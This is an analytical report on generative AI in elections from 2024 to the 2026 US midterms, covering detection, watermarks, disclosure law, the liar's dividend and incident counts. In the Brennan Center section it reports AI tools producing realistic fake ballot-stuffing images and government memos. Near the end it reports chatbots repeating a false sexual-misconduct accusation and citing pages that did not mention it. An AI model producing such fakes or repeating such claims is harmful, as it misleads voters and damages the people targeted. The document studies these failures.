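Even a perfect AI detector could not establish whether a post was true, because campaigns, journalists and ordinary people now use AI for honest work, and a cheapfake may contain no AI. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend looking for suspicious coordination between accounts, which does not require anyone to decide what is true. This approach could wrongly flag real grassroots campaigns, which can also produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

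AI companies can also look for suspicious use of their own models, as OpenAI did with the Iranian operation. Judging by Musser's cost estimates, this is a limited deterrent to operators who have an alternative. If an open-source model performs 90% as well as a monitored commercial one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. But monitoring can expose an operation, which the estimate does not include.

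### Watermarks, labels and the law

Watermarks are more reliable than detectors that look for traces of AI, but they work only if the developer adds them, and many capable open-source models can be used without them.

Another approach is to attach provenance data to a file so that people can check where it came from. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study in which this made people question manipulated media, but sometimes also made them disbelieve honest media that had no provenance data. They prefer shared databases of known fakes, which would let one platform recognise an image that fact-checkers had already debunked on another. These databases can slow the spread of a fake, but only after someone has identified it.

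Visible warning labels have helped only a little in experiments. The 2025 report describes one in which participants watched deepfakes of a public figure alongside real clips. Warnings raised the share of people who identified the deepfake from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people who saw a warning still did not identify it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Those that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must do the same, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Covert operations are unlikely to obey a disclosure rule, so the developers' duty to mark content probably matters more against propaganda.

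California also requires companies to add provenance data to AI-generated images and to offer free tools for detecting AI-made media. Yet *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots do not look for this data. Having chatbots check for it before answering should fix this part of the problem, but would not help with images that have no provenance data.

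### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. In the first part of the study, researchers gave six chatbots false claims about American elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, although they made some factual errors. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the claim that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

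The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Ahmed reports that every tool the researchers tested produced convincing false content, including a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves.

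*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center repeated the image-generation tests on six tools in October, only one company had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had sometimes produced. Google's Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

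The tests show that the safeguards are inconsistent, but they don't measure how often voters make or see such images. General chatbots are not specialised detectors, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best available tools perform. The chatbot results still matter because a voter unsure about a picture is more likely to ask a familiar chatbot than to find a forensic expert.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

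The 2025 report cites two papers for the liar's dividend. Both papers study warnings and other measures against misinformation, but they do not test whether politicians benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about real political scandals and then hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media. The video result may not last, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available.

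People who think they see more AI-made campaign material also have less confidence in elections. Labarre and Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found this pattern in two surveys of 1,003 and 1,059 American adults, conducted during and after the 2024 presidential election. The surveys measured how much AI content people believed they had seen, not how much they had seen. The finding is also only a correlation. Suspected fakes may reduce confidence in elections, but people who already distrust elections may also be quicker to suspect fakes.

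People who were more familiar with technology were less willing to tolerate such material from candidates, while people who distrusted professional news media were more willing. Willingness to tolerate it had no independent link to confidence in elections.

If perceived exposure does reduce confidence, warnings about AI could reduce it too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist discussion of AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may even want their operations to be discovered, because the discovery can cause as much confusion as the deception. But staying silent about real operations would leave editors and voters less able to recognise them. A public warning can limit both problems by including how many people an operation reached, as well as what it tried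 to do.

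## What happened in the elections of 2024 and 2025?

People used AI in many elections in 2024 and 2025, sometimes to deceive voters and often for ordinary campaigning. Nobody has shown that it changed a result, although very few studies could have detected a small effect.

A list of incidents can show that people used AI, but counting how often they used it to deceive also requires judging their intent. Establishing whether AI changed votes is even harder.

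### How often did people use AI?

Estimates of how many recent elections involved AI range from about a sixth to nearly all. TechInformed reported before the British election of July 2024 that the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. But according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Manufacturing Deceit*, experts have identified AI tools in use around nearly every national election since at least mid-2023. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a global network of researchers, found AI use in 80% of the 50 countries it studied for 2024, with 215 incidents overall.

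These estimates can all be right. CETaS counted only interference, which excludes a candidate openly using AI to translate a speech, while the other two counted any use of AI. Each election also counts only once, whether it had one fake photograph or a thousand. As AI tools become common, the share of elections with some AI use will approach 100% and will be a poor measure of how much AI-generated content voters saw.

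CETaS also counted individual cases that went viral and confirmed just 16 in the British election, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The European Centre for Counterterrorism and Intelligence Studies reports that CETaS found 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Counting only viral cases is a sensible way to find the content most likely to matter, but it misses anything that circulated in private groups.

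Other researchers and journalists kept lists of AI content related to elections. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* reports that, a few months before the 2024 American presidential election, Brookings' own database and three others each had fewer than 100 examples. A team at Purdue University had almost 500, because it included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017. Brookings considers even this collection far from representative. An item gets onto such a list only if someone notices it, recognises it as AI and reports it, and nobody knows how much political content the lists should be compared with.

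Low global counts can also hide heavy use in one country. *AI & 2024 Election Disinformation* (Links, 2025) found that AI-generated content was an important part of disinformation campaigns around Namibia's November 2024 elections. A list of deepfakes would also miss uses that the public can't see. At a panel described in EDMO's *Generative AI and disinformation in 2024 elections*, Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed to the growing use of language models to analyse voter data and target messages.

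Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on the company's services. The figure covers the election periods in ten countries and the EU.

This is a share of the misinformation that fact-checkers reviewed, so it does not mean that less than 1% of election posts used AI. Fact-checkers review only a small part of what people post and may not recognise AI content. The figure also doesn't measure how many people saw each item. In Clegg's wording, the AI content is political but the total includes misinformation on every subject. If a third of that total was political, AI could account for almost 3% of political misinformation, which is still a small share.

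Meta also has an interest in showing that its policies worked, and it can only count what appears on its own services. Clegg notes that fake videos about the American election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead. Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading American politicians in the month before the vote. Many of these requests may have been meant as jokes, but their number shows that a list of 78 or 215 incidents captures little of the demand.

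### How much of it was deceptive?

The best-known study of this question is Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They analysed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They counted a case as deceptive if someone meant to make people believe something false, such as that a candidate had said something they hadn't. They counted parody, chatbot errors and open use by campaigns as non-deceptive.

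Of the 78 cases, 39 were non-deceptive, and campaigning was the most common use among them. In 19 of 22 campaigning cases, the apparent aim was to improve the campaign's materials. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars to present the news so that the government could not punish them for it.

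WIRED's journalists were looking for notable cases, so half is a poor estimate of the share of all AI use that is deceptive. Routine uses, such as a campaign worker drafting an email with ChatGPT, aren't newsworthy, and successful deception may never be recorded. The missing routine uses probably far outnumber the missing deceptions, in which case the true share is well below half.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each deceptive item could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. This is good evidence that AI was unnecessary for the fakes in the database, but weaker evidence about campaigns that need many versions of a fake, since a thousand versions at $300 each would cost $300,000.

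Cheapfakes were much more common than deepfakes in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, which found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the American election. In Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common. Someone made one Indian cheapfake with only a few cuts, removing the word "not" from the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's statement that Narendra Modi would not win.

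### Cases from 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a political consultant commissioned the call from a street magician, who said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet*, state election officials testified that the call had no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years. However, statewide turnout could not have shown an effect as small as 200 people staying home.

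Taiwan's election the same month included what Microsoft called its first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) describes how a China-based operation used deepfake videos to promote hoaxes, including a "secret history" of the outgoing leader, Tsai Ing-wen. People quickly exposed the videos and published corrections. Her party's candidate, Lai Ching-te, won the presidency.

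Indonesian politicians used AI openly. Golkar's deputy chairman posted an AI-generated video on X in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, appears to endorse the party's candidates (Michigan Public, 2024). Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's son-in-law, had Golkar's support and won the presidency. AI-generated cartoon avatars had also made Prabowo, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable. Few viewers can have thought the Suharto video was real, and the cartoons made no factual claims. Prabowo's win does not show how much the video or the avatars helped him.

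In Romania, the Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election on 6 December 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled poorly for most of the campaign, had won the first round after a surge of attention on TikTok. Intelligence documents that the president declassified described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. They also described one user paying $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

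The published evidence in the Romanian case was about coordinated accounts and hidden money, neither of which requires AI. It did not show that AI-generated content caused Georgescu's rise, and it could not show how many of his voters the TikTok campaign had won over. The court's ruling does mention the use of AI among the irregularities, and the case often appears in lists of AI interference.

In 2025, CETaS turned to newer kinds of misuse. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) covers attempts to reduce turnout, more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk, and financial scams that exploit elections. Stockwell adds that some political parties are making the problem worse.

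Days before Ireland's presidential election of October 2025, a fake news bulletin circulated on Facebook in which presenters from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, appeared to report that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Connolly condemned it as an attempt to mislead voters, and Meta removed it. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes. A fake like this can keep a candidate's supporters at home without changing their opinions, because those who believe it have no reason to vote. But it is also easy to disprove, since the candidate only has to say that she is still running.

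In the Netherlands, journalists revealed shortly before the October 2025 election that two MPs from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom were behind a Facebook page that published AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Wilders apologised. Timmermans's alliance lost seats and he resigned as leader. Parties lose seats for many reasons, so his defeat doesn't show that the images worked, just as Connolly's victory doesn't show that the fake bulletin failed.

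### Did AI change any results?

Most researchers who studied the 2024 elections concluded that AI had little effect. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that CETaS found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered a result in places including Britain, the EU, Taiwan and India. The American campaign had far more viral AI disinformation, though CETaS still called the volume moderate. DIGIT reports that it included bot farms that imitated American voters, but CETaS again found no evidence of a measurable effect on the result. Carr and Köhler also judged AI disinformation rarer and less effective than people had expected.

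"No evidence of a measurable effect" can mean that a careful search found nothing or that the method used could not have detected an effect. Counting viral cases cannot show whether they changed votes, because there is no control group. Polls do not help much either, because a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. A fake that swayed 0.2% of voters could decide a very close election, but a simple randomised study would need about a million people in each group to detect that effect reliably, and covert operators will not randomise who sees their fakes.

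The evidence is stronger against large effects. Fact-checkers, platforms, intelligence agencies and journalists spent 2024 looking for AI fakes, and the viral ones they found numbered in the tens in each country. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the claims about immigrants eating pets or the falsehoods about hurricane relief, two major false narratives in the last weeks of the American campaign.

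Kapoor and Narayanan give another reason to expect small effects. They argue that false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them, so additional stories compete for the same audience without winning over opponents. They limit the argument mainly to polarised, close contests between parties with similar resources, and it would not cover a country where one side dominates the media. It also applies only if a campaign needs to win over opponents, whereas the fake bulletin in Ireland was aimed at people who already supported Connolly.

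AI probably did not cause large swings in the well-studied elections of 2024, but it may have had small effects. It could also have effects other than changing votes. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers who tested the liar's dividend, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemingly been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Someone who becomes angrier at a party they already opposed will vote the same way, so this effect would not show up in election results.

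### The 2026 midterms

AI use was much more visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. That implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so low that part of the increase may come from a more thorough search for such ads. Still, a campaign can avoid the distribution bottleneck by buying airtime.

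The most detailed public count of AI advertisements comes from researchers who track American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 by May and at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the total at 220 advertisements and at least $137 million by mid-October. The researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for signs of AI in the advertisements they already tracked. They say this is an undercount.

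In the September count, Republican candidates and their allies sponsored 80% of the advertisements, and pro-Democratic sponsors were responsible for 11%. Overall, 69% of the advertisements had no disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some of the advertisements by searching for disclaimers. No federal law requires disclosure, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the gaps in disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

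NPR has stated that AI advertisements did not sway voters, but the counts cannot support this because they measure only advertisements and money. Shortly before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) described the electoral effect as "yet to be seen", and a spending total published a week after the vote does not establish what that effect was. A more cautious claim is that nobody has shown that the advertisements won votes.

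There are reasons to doubt that AI campaign ads won many votes. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that voters on both the left and the right distrust AI, so advertisers who use it risk a backlash. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that the ads mostly excite online influencers who already support the candidate. That could bring in donations and followers without winning over local voters. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that an ad can have a lasting emotional effect even on people who know it is synthetic.

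James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target of AI-generated advertisements. In March, Reuters reported on one by the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, according to The Express Tribune (2026). In it, an AI version of Talarico read out his old social media posts and appeared to admire them. Whether this was a deceptive use of AI is a matter of judgement, since he had written the posts but never filmed the video, and a small label in the corner said "AI-generated". PolitiFact found that the group Citizens for Sanity had posted six more AI advertisements mocking him with invented scenes and lines.

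On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The research company Graphika and others linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

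The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. In the Brennan Center's tests earlier that year, chatbots had rejected familiar false claims about elections. A new accusation is harder to reject because there may be no reliable reporting yet, so a chatbot that searches the web may find only the false story. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September.

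Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and used to lead the American government's centre on foreign influence, argues that chatbots gave the claim more authority and a much broader audience than a social media post could. The added authority is plausible, since people ask a chatbot because they want an answer. The evidence for a broader audience is thin, because NewsGuard's test of how the tools responded does not show how many voters asked them about Talarico during those hours. Brandt also says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence the chatbots or simply benefited from their mistake.

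Elliott (2026) reported in *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race* that Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat to win a statewide race in Texas since 1994. The video and the advertisements were not enough to defeat him, but they may have lost him votes. If 100,000 of the people who saw the video on its first day were Texans who went on to vote, and one in a hundred of them abandoned him because of it, he would have lost 1,000 votes, too few to notice in the result of an election in which millions vote.
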